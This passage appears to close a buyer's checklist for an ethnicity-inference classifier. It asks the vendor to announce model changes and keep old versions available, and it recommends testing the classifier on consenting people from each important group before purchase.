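7. Will you tell us when the model changes, and let us keep using the old version? Otherwise, an apparent change in the buyer's customers could be a change in the software.

The buyer should also test the classifier on a few hundred people from each important group who have agreed to state their ethnicity, and use the results to decide whether to buy it.
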